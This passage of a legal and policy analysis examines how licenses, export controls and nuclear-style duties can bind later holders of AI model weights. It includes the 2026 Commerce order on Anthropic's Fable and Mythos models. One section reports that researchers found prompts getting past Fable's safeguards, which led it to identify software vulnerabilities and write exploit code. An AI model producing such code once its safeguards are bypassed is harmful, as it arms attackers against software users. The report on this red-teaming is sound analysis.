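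Copyright would solve much of this problem. An American copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement without proving any loss, but usually only if it registered the work before the infringement began. The Copyright Office, however, refuses to register material without a human author. Under *Jacobsen*, developers who give software away can still bring a claim, since the court recognized that they benefit economically in other ways, such as by gaining a reputation and attracting improvements. The company in that case later agreed to pay $100,000 to settle.

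#### Whether Company A wants to sue

As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce restrictions on harmful use. Developers had suspended some accounts, but suspension works only while the customer depends on the developer's own service. Developers had not sued when people breached the licenses of open image generators by making nonconsensual sexual images of others. The San Francisco City Attorney sued under public law the operators of websites that made such images.

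Cost is only part of the explanation, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. Many of them train their models on material from websites whose terms forbid it. If A argued that such terms bind everyone, website owners could use the same argument against A in their own lawsuits. Losing could be worse, because every other user would learn that the license has no force. Henderson and Lemley expect developers to enforce terms against competitors long before they enforce terms that protect the public.

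A license can influence people even if nobody enforces it. Large companies often obey legally doubtful terms to avoid litigation, and many people feel bound by a contract whether or not a court would enforce it. But Henderson and Lemley point out that Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for good-faith research, so it may deter careful researchers while criminals ignore it.

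### Why courts resist conditions that run with goods

The start-up's position would be different if M were a piece of land. In *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), the buyer of the garden in London's Leicester Square had promised to keep it as an open garden. A later owner who knew of the promise but had not made it himself wanted to build there, and the English court held him to it. American law also lets some promises about land bind later owners, typically if the original parties intended this, the promise concerns the use of the land, and the new owner had notice.

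Land suits such restrictions because it stays in one place and rarely changes hands. A buyer can search a public register, and neighbors who benefit from the restriction have a reason to enforce it. Goods usually have none of these features. A shopper cannot be expected to investigate every previous owner of a kettle. Courts also became suspicious of restrictions on goods because manufacturers had used them to fix resale prices and keep out competitors.

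The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee examined the problem in "Equitable Servitudes on Chattels" (1928). A servitude is a restriction that stays with property when the owner changes, and chattels are movable goods. One of his examples was a ship whose buyer knew the seller had already promised its use to a coal company. A British court had held the buyer to that arrangement in 1926. Chafee thought courts should allow some restrictions on goods, but he recognized that restrictions could burden trade and that their purpose mattered in each case.

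The US Supreme Court took a firmer line in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold some printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, then refilled and resold them. Lexmark sued these companies for patent infringement. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, whatever the customer had promised. Lexmark might still sue the customer under the contract, but it could not use its patents against the refillers.

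The Court worried that ordinary trade would suffer if patent rights survived a sale. A garage that repairs and resells used cars, for example, could face claims from the owners of patents on thousands of parts. Software companies try to avoid this rule by licensing copies of their programs instead of selling them, and courts have often accepted the distinction. Company A could do the same with M, but if it has no copyright or other exclusive right in the weights, it may have nothing to license.

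Some of the usual objections to restrictions on goods apply less strongly to M. A repository can display the restrictions next to every copy, and a register could record them under the model's hash or fingerprint. A ban on removing safeguards also doesn't fix prices or exclude competitors. But if courts let developers attach any condition they liked to weights, A could also forbid later users to criticize it or train a rival model. A legislature could choose which conditions should bind later holders, and a regulator could enforce them without proving any loss to A.

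California's AI Transparency Act takes a small step in this direction. It requires certain providers of generative AI to build hidden labels into the content their systems produce, and to require by contract that any licensee keep the labeling function. A provider that learns a licensee has removed the function must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that providers will have much incentive to enforce these terms. The statutory duty to stop is still stronger than a private promise, because it does not depend on whether the weights have copyright protection. It is less clear what happens when someone gets the system from the licensee and has no license for the provider to revoke.

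### How often restrictions disappear

Two studies from 2025 measured what happens to license terms in practice. Laufer and colleagues, whose family trees of Hugging Face models appeared earlier, compared each derivative's declared license with its parent's. They found a ranking of the licenses in which 84% of license changes were from a higher license to a lower one. Seven of the top eight were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licenses, which are all restrictive. So when a derivative's license changed, it usually became more permissive.

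In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models to the applications that programmers built with them. They collected information on 1.6 million models and searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for about 9,000 of the most popular. A program checked that the code ran a model and did not just mention it. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

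Jewitt and colleagues found a license conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. In most of these conflicts, the model had a license written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licenses led to an application with the same type of license. For copyleft licenses, the share was 25.3%, perhaps because programmers have had decades to get used to them.

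The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in only 3.2% of links when they used a European Commission table of compatible licenses, and in 1.1% when they used a table from an earlier study. They attribute the gap to the older tables, which don't represent restrictions on use. Their own table assumes that an application must include the model's license terms. Yet many applications contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where its page still displays the license. A programmer who publishes such an application has not distributed any weights and may not have broken the license.

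The higher figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many programmers broke the law, but it suggests that many users of these applications would never learn about the restrictions from the application's own license. Much of this seems to be carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues' software could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts by suggesting another license. A repository could prevent many omissions by automatically copying the parent's terms whenever someone declares a derivative, though this would not help when uploaders hide a derivative's origin.

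### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. According to besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Cursor's marketing said the company had further trained a base model but did not name it. Users soon spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company to explain. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

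The obvious concern was the license's display clause. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue exceeded $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, well above the $20 million threshold described in Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). According to besthub.dev, a less reliable source than the others, Moonshot employees found that the two models used an identical tokenizer, the component that divides text into pieces, and publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with the license.

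Moonshot's official response was friendlier. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the company congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have replaced the display clause with other terms, in which case Cursor did not break the license by leaving out Kimi's name. Outsiders cannot tell because the agreement's terms are not public.

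The episode shows that outsiders can discover a hidden base model within days and that publicity can make a company acknowledge it without a lawsuit. But conditions were unusually favorable, because Composer 2 was a prominent product with expert users and Cursor had a reputation to protect. Anyone can also see whether a product displays a name, while a ban on using a model for fraud is harder to check because that use happens in private.

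Cursor's model also shows how differently licenses and statutes can treat a derivative. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. By that estimate, Cursor added about three times as much computation as Moonshot had used, or nine times the European threshold for modifiers. Moonshot's display clause, by contrast, applies to derivatives however much someone has changed them.

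### The move to permissive terms

Some developers are dropping use restrictions altogether. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, introduced the OpenMDW license in 2025. Its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) argued that ordinary software licenses were not designed for AI models, and that many licenses written for open-weight models excluded certain users or uses.

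OpenMDW lets people use, change and share a model for any purpose, including commercial ones. It covers patents, trade secrets and database rights as well as copyright, so users have permission whichever of these rights turns out to apply to weights. People who redistribute the model must keep the license and notices, but they need not publish their changes or restrict what later users do.

The Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1 on May 28 and announced that NVIDIA would use it for future models in four families, including Nemotron. The AI company Arcee adopted it for all its Trinity models a day later (Atkins, 2026, *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*). Permissive terms were already common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found them on 61.4% of 500 leading models.

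A developer that moves from OpenRAIL to OpenMDW gives up a legal claim that might have worked against a user who had clicked to accept the terms, but that was worth much less against someone who got the model after it had been copied several times. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a similar choice by a group assessing AI systems meant for public benefit. The group put its "do no harm" requirement in separate assessment criteria instead of the license, partly because of the license's "lack of downstream enforceability".

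In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, to approve OpenMDW 1.1. Dolan (2026) submitted the request in *For Approval*. The initiative's definition forbids restrictions on fields of use, so no license that bans military or medical uses can qualify. OpenMDW has no such bans, but its conditions still drew objections. Chestek (2026), a lawyer, warned in *For Approval* that its termination clause could cause users to lose their entire business for failing to perform "an impossible task". Much of the debate concerned whether someone who starts a copyright lawsuit should lose the license, and Dolan replied that the initiative had approved a comparable clause before.

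## Export controls and the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

A developer's license might not bind someone who never agreed to it, but export control law applies to anyone who handles a controlled item, including people who have never dealt with the original seller. It could therefore bind the third or fourth holder of Model M as firmly as the first. A deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

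### How a control stays with an item

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover only items "subject to the EAR". Broadly, these are items in the United States, items of American origin anywhere, and some foreign items that contain American parts or were made with American technology.

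Most items subject to the EAR can go to most countries without a license. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The bureau keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and its own license requirements.

Suppose the list included M and required a license for every country. Each party that passed M on would then need a license. Company A would need one to export M to a firm in Brazil. If the Brazilian firm then wanted to send M to Chile, that would be a re-export, and the firm would need an American license even if it had never done business in the United States. The Chilean recipient would also need a license to give M to another Chilean company or put it to a different end use, since either would be an in-country transfer.

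If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations also treat this as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". An American laboratory may therefore need a license before it lets a foreign engineer on its staff read a controlled design. U.S. permanent residents do not count as foreign under this rule.

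The foreign direct product rules extend American export controls to certain items made abroad with American technology or in plants that rely on American equipment. In 2020 the United States used such a rule to stop factories in Taiwan from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

The regulations also contain ten general prohibitions. General Prohibition Ten bars people from selling, buying, financing, storing, using, transporting or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. This applies even to people who took no part in the violation. In March 2022 the bureau published a list of about 100 aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of new controls, and warned that refueling or repairing any of them, even inside Russia, could violate General Prohibition Ten.

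If M were a controlled item and someone smuggled a copy abroad, General Prohibition Ten would bar a cloud company that knew about the smuggling from storing or running the copy, and would bar a buyer who knew from fine-tuning it. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so deliberately not asking is no defense. But the prohibition does not bind a person who downloads a renamed copy with no sign of its origin, because that person does not know about the violation.

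### The 2025 control on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the Commerce Control List. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covers the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

The bureau chose weights because they are hard for an adversary to reproduce. Model architectures are often public, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Like other regulators, the bureau used training compute as a proxy for ability. It left out models below 10^26 FLOP because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar ones, so a control would have achieved little.

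Exporters would have needed a license for every destination, and the bureau would normally have refused it. The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied and partner destinations, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a license if they took specified security measures. They could keep the weights at data centers in most other countries, but not in China, Russia or other places under an American arms embargo. Their foreign employees could also work with the weights without a license.

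Unlike SB 53, the rule would have applied to the 40-person firm that bought M. Whatever its size or research budget, the firm would have needed a license to send M to a Brazilian customer.

The rule covered foreign-made weights if the developer had trained them on advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. The bureau found that many foreign developers of advanced models were using such hardware. A developer could not avoid the rule by finishing the training on other chips, because the weights stayed covered after fine-tuning or compression.

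The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned cloud companies that if they trained a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the trusted destinations, there was a substantial risk that the customer would send the weights home. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to do so. If the customer did, the cloud company had to apply for an export license or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it might be guilty of aiding a violation. The bureau placed no new restriction on access through an API, so foreign customers could have continued to use M on Company A's servers.

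### Which descendants the rule covered

The rule counted all the operations in a model's original training and in any later training. For a simple network, the bureau gave the total as 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. Each piece of data takes about 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. If M had a trillion weights and Company A trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the total would be:

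6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26

While M remained closed-weight, every fine-tuned version would inherit this total and stay above 10^26, so even a version fine-tuned for $2.50 would have needed an export license, as M did. Because the duty fell on whoever exported the weights, the bureau did not have to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it, as the drafters of SB 1047 and the European guidelines did.

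The control no longer applied once a model's weights were published. Company A could therefore have published M without a license, even though it would have needed one to send M to a single firm in Brazil. The bureau judged that the benefits of open-weight models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

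The bureau did not want people to bring an open-weight model under the rule by fine-tuning it slightly, but it did want to cover a powerful closed-weight model that someone had built on a published one. It used a reference figure, R, which is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best published model. A model derived from published weights was controlled only if it met three conditions:

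- Its total training, including its parent's, was at least 10^26 FLOP.
- That total was not below R.
- The additional training exceeded the limit L, where L = max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × R).

The two parts of the third condition give the same limit when R is 10^26. The percentage applies if R is higher, and the fixed figure applies if it is lower.

| Published parent's training (FLOP) | Additional training | R | Limit L | Is the new model controlled? |
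|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 9×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | No, because the total is below 10^26 |
| 9×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 9×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | No, because the addition is below L |
| 9×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 9×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | Yes |
| 3×10^26 (M) | 5×10^25 | 3×10^26 | 7.5×10^25 | No, because the addition is below L |
| 3×10^26 (M) | 5×10^25 | 1.6×10^26 | 4×10^25 | Yes |

The last two rows show the same change to the same model. They differ because R depends on how efficiently someone could have reproduced the best published model, not on how much compute Company A used. A customer could not work out R from M's records. An exporter could rely on guidance from the bureau, if it had published any, or ask for a ruling. To make R more predictable, the rule specified that it should not fall when training methods improved.

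The rule also gave two values for the fixed figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote 2×10^25 FLOP in the introduction but 2.5×10^25 in the regulation itself, which would normally prevail. A customer who fine-tuned a published model with 2.2×10^25 FLOP would have exceeded only the first figure.

If Company A had published the weights of a model, the rule would also have let other companies freely export closed-weight models trained with less compute. For example, if the published model had been trained with 3×10^26 operations, a competitor could have exported one trained with 2×10^26. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice follows the same reasoning.

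The rule could also cover distilled models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, its developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations spent training it. Suppose a rival used 5×10^24 FLOP to train a small model, with a fifth of those operations on M's answers. The small model would be far below 10^26 FLOP by itself, but adding M's 3×10^26 would bring it under the rule.

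This rule was broader than the distillation clause in New York's original RAISE Act, but it would have been hard to apply. A rival that had used M only through an API might not know how much compute went into M, and the government would have had the usual difficulty proving distillation. If the rival trained its model outside the United States, the rule would have applied only if the rival used chips subject to the EAR or the weights later came under American jurisdiction in some other way.

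### The rule's end in May 2025

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

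Lawyers describe the rule's status differently. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while a 2026 Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, nobody ever had to get a license under ECCN 4E091. The older controls on sending advanced chips to China continued.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

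Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. In response to the prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's report reached the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

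According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either product, anywhere in the world, without a license from the Commerce Department. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the 2025 rule would have exempted. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

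Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both products for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit code. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who gave the government's side, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic's tests are relevant because restricting Fable would do little good if a free model gave the same help, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

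On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the restriction on Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos without a license to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable on July 1.

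For those four days, the government treated two products built on the same model differently, and it had first readmitted the one with fewer safeguards. That makes sense for a control on who receives a product, since the approved organizations were few and trusted. But it also means that the order depended on the combination of the model, its safeguards and its users, rather than on the weights alone.

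### The legal basis for the letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once and does not require a public rulemaking. Just Security notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes before issuing a broader public rule.

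The June 12 letter cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

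Neither provision fits the letter well. The first concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, think the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but they call the worldwide reach unprecedented. On the second provision, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the act requires for emerging technologies. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence Commerce had relied on and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction.

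### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if Fable was a controlled item, Commerce still needed a license requirement that covered what Anthropic was doing. Anthropic kept the weights on servers and sent users only the model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers users abroad separately from foreign users inside the United States.

For foreign users inside the United States, Commerce had to show that Anthropic had "released" technology to them. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review also compares Fable with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run. Sharing object code is not a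 deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

The comparison is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. Anthropic's better argument for those users is that it sent no part of the model abroad. Mayer Brown's lawyers point to three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no software or technology was transferred. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

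One of Commerce's two possible replies was that repeated access lets a rival distill the model, so access slowly transfers its abilities. The danger is real, but the argument would be hard to apply to a customer who asks Fable to correct a spreadsheet. The 2025 rule dealt with distillation more narrowly, by controlling the weights of the distilled model once someone had trained it.

The other reply is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled exports. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon might qualify, and supplying them to a foreign user through a model would then be an export even if the model's weights stayed in the United States. But this theory supports a ban only on particular answers. To justify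 blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones. The letter named the models but did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

The objections are stronger than the replies, at least for ordinary use of Fable. No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

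### Whether the letter bound anyone besides Anthropic

An "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement on the person it informs. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12 that "you must submit an application" before exporting either model. The June 26 letter went to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The order named models, but the published wording points to a license requirement for one company.

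It is less clear whether the cloud hosts were also under an order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had offered Fable on their platforms, and Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it would re-enable access there as quickly as possible. That statement is equally consistent with the hosts having been under an order and with Anthropic having withdrawn its own product. Commerce could also have sent the hosts separate letters, which it normally keeps private.

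Even a host that had not received a letter could not safely have kept serving Fable to foreign users. If this involved an unlicensed export by Anthropic, a host that knew about the order would have risked violating General Prohibition Ten or aiding a violation. That risk depended on Anthropic's license requirement and on Commerce being right that access is an export.

A letter to one company may not restrict a later owner of the model. Suppose Company A receives a similar letter about M and then sells the weights to the 40-person firm, which is American. A sale between American companies within the country is not usually an export. The buyer has received no letter, so it could offer M to foreign customers without a license unless some other rule applied. Commerce could send the buyer a letter after learning of the sale, and it could accuse Company A of evasion if A had arranged the sale to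 get around the original letter. Under ECCN 4E091, by contrast, the buyer would have needed a license to send the weights abroad as soon as it owned them.

It is also unclear whether the letter covered fine-tuned copies released under other names, because it identified the models by product name, as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The 2025 rule had detailed provisions for deciding this.

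Commerce could have avoided both problems with a published control. The lawyers writing on Mondaq suggest that it use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the list, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Such an entry would bind anyone who exported a model that fit the description. It would also let other developers see in advance whether their models were likely to be covered.

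### What Anthropic promised

The June 30 letter cited promises by Anthropic as the basis for ending the controls. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

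Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give government evaluators early access to models that substantially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will quickly investigate significant bypasses of those safeguards, tell officials about them and share the new safeguards for testing. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and work with other developers toward a voluntary industry standard.

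The government thus gave up a restriction on two models in return for promises from the company that made them. Unlike the restriction, the promises apply to models that Anthropic has not yet built. They are also more useful for safety, because officials will learn about dangers that an export license would never reveal. But they bind only Anthropic. A company that bought Fable's weights would not have promised to report misuse or let anyone test the next version.

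The commitments are also weaker than legal duties because Anthropic announced no penalty for breaking them. The company called for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. For now, the main pressure on it is the possibility of another letter. On June 26 Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, and Anthropic had already seen how quickly such a letter could shut down its best products.

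The government obtained something similar from OpenAI without a published order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners, and Axios reported that the company called the government's reviews unsustainable. Informal arrangements like this can change with each new model or official, and outsiders cannot easily check whether either side keeps its promises.

One result of the June dispute did apply to a particular product. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks it over 99% of the time, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic runs the classifier alongside the model, so someone who bought or stole only the weights would not have it.

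### Chips, servers and copied files

Export controls work best on things that are hard to make and hard to move unnoticed. Weights are hard to make but easy to move. If each of M's trillion weights takes two bytes, M is about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. In explaining the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. A single theft could therefore make every later license requirement for those weights irrelevant.

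The bureau therefore controlled advanced chips in the same rule. Factories, warehouses and data centers are easier to find than files, and a country without enough chips cannot train its own version of M. Most countries outside the trusted group would have had a basic allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data-center companies that met strict security conditions could have received more.

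Physical goods also get past export controls. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so limits on large clusters do more to stop a government from building a rival to M than to stop a criminal group from using a stolen copy.

The June order relied on another physical control point, the servers that run a closed-weight model. Anthropic could turn off Fable worldwide within hours because users had no copies. The order would have been useless if Anthropic had published the weights. It was also crude, even for a closed-weight model. According to Cybersecurity News, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work.

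A control on weights can still be useful without a border check. While only a few companies hold M, officials know whom to supervise. If a copy is found abroad, the weight-comparison tests described earlier could help show that it came from M. The control would then give prosecutors a charge to bring and cloud companies a reason to refuse the copy. It would be less effective against a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to fear American prosecutors.

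A more basic limitation is that export controls govern who receives M but seldom how anyone runs it. Under the 2025 rule, Company A could have deployed M across the United States without testing it, filtering dangerous requests or reporting an accident. The 40-person firm could have done the same, as long as it exported nothing. Neither company would have broken the rule by serving an American criminal.

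Conditions on a license can fill part of this gap. The bureau already planned to require security measures from companies that received weights under the main exception. It could also grant a license only if the recipient agreed to test each modified version, report incidents and obtain the same promises from the next holder. The recipient would have positive duties under a law with serious penalties. But these conditions would apply only to people who needed a license, so a company that bought M and used it only within the United States would still have no such duties. Anthropic improved Fable's safeguards in June partly because it wanted its customers back, whereas a domestic company with no foreign users or employees could have ignored a similar letter.

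## Nuclear material, aircraft and contaminated land: duties that pass to the next holder

Export controls seldom govern how a holder runs a model, and courts are suspicious of private restrictions that follow goods from owner to owner. But governments have attached duties to some kinds of dangerous property for decades. Uranium exported for power stations remains subject to the exporting country's conditions. Operators of second-hand aircraft must correct unsafe features of the original design, and someone who buys polluted land in the United States may have to pay for its cleanup. People can process, modify or mix these things, so lawmakers had to deal with the same problem that fine-tuning and merging create for a duty attached to Model M.

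### Uranium and the plutonium made from it

Australia sells uranium only to places that have agreed by treaty how they will use it, and it calls the material these treaties cover "Australian obligated nuclear material". According to the 2023–24 annual report of ASNO, Australia's nuclear safeguards office, 25 such agreements covered 43 countries and Taiwan. At the end of 2023 they applied to about 238,700 tonnes. Most of this was depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, but it also included 232 tonnes of plutonium in used reactor fuel.

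That plutonium formed after Australia exported the uranium, when uranium atoms in reactor fuel absorbed neutrons. According to *Australia's Uranium Export policy*, a page from the foreign ministry (DFAT), the government aims to keep both the uranium and its derivatives from benefiting any military program.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement between the Government of Australia and the European Atomic Energy Community* (2012) sets the terms for Australian uranium in the EU. The treaty covers a shipment once Australia has given written notice and the European side has confirmed in writing that it will hold the material on those terms and that the recipient is authorized. The material must stay in peaceful use. Nobody may enrich it to 20% or more uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, without written consent from both sides. Exports from the EU need Australia's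 consent unless they go to a country Australia has already approved.

The treaty binds governments and Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, and each side must ensure that the companies it authorizes comply. National law can then bind the companies directly. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material* (2011) forbids companies licensed by the commission to receive, process, transfer or use such material for military purposes. An American fuel company must obey this rule even if it has never dealt with an Australian mine.

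The consent rule for enrichment suggests a way to regulate changes to M. Most power reactors use fuel well below 20% uranium-235, so producing it does not require that consent. An AI law could similarly let a buyer fine-tune M to translate contracts but require permission before training it on data about dangerous pathogens. Whether a change needs permission would then depend on its purpose, which a compute threshold does not measure.

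### How inspectors account for mixed uranium

A Japanese power company might buy Australian uranium, have it converted to a gas in Canada and enriched in France, and load the finished fuel into a reactor at home. The plants mix uranium from many countries, so nobody can tell afterward which atoms came from Australia. DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports* explains the two accounting rules that governments use instead of tracking atoms.

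Under the equivalence rule, when Australian uranium loses its separate identity in a mixture, the same quantity of the mixture counts as Australian. A company cannot substitute material of lower quality, such as depleted uranium for enriched. Under the proportionality rule, if a plant processes or irradiates a mixture, the obligated share of the output equals the obligated share of the input:

obligated output = total output × (obligated input ÷ total input)

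Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 40 tonnes of Australian uranium and 60 tonnes that carry no obligation. It produces 10 tonnes of enriched uranium and 90 tonnes of depleted uranium. Because 40% of the input was obligated, 4 tonnes of the enriched uranium and 36 tonnes of the depleted uranium are obligated too. If a reactor burns fuel that is 40% obligated and produces 100 kilograms of plutonium, 40 kilograms of it are also obligated.

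These rules cannot guarantee that no Australian atom enters a weapon. DFAT acknowledges this, and describes the goal as ensuring that obligated material adds nothing to the quantity or quality of military material. A harder problem, which critics raised with a committee of the Parliament of Australia, is that exports could free a customer's own uranium for military use even if the accounts balanced perfectly.

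### A model merged from several parents

Suppose a firm merges M with another model, N, by averaging their weights, with M counting for 40%. Under the proportionality rule, 40% of the merged model would carry M's duties. The owner of 10 tonnes of enriched uranium, 4 of them obligated, can send 4 tonnes to a civilian reactor and treat the other 6 as unobligated. Nobody can divide the merged model this way, because every weight in it combines weights from both M and N. The firm's duty to test must therefore cover the whole model or not apply at all.

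The percentage is also a poor guide to danger. If M can help a novice make a pathogen and N can't, the merged model might keep that ability in full or lose it completely. The percentage can even misrepresent descent, because people usually merge models that share an ancestor. Suppose N is itself a fine-tuned version of M, so that N = M + D, where D is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The merged model is then:

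0.4M + 0.6(M + D) = M + 0.6D

The recipe gives M only 40% of the influence, but the result is M plus part of the fine-tuning.

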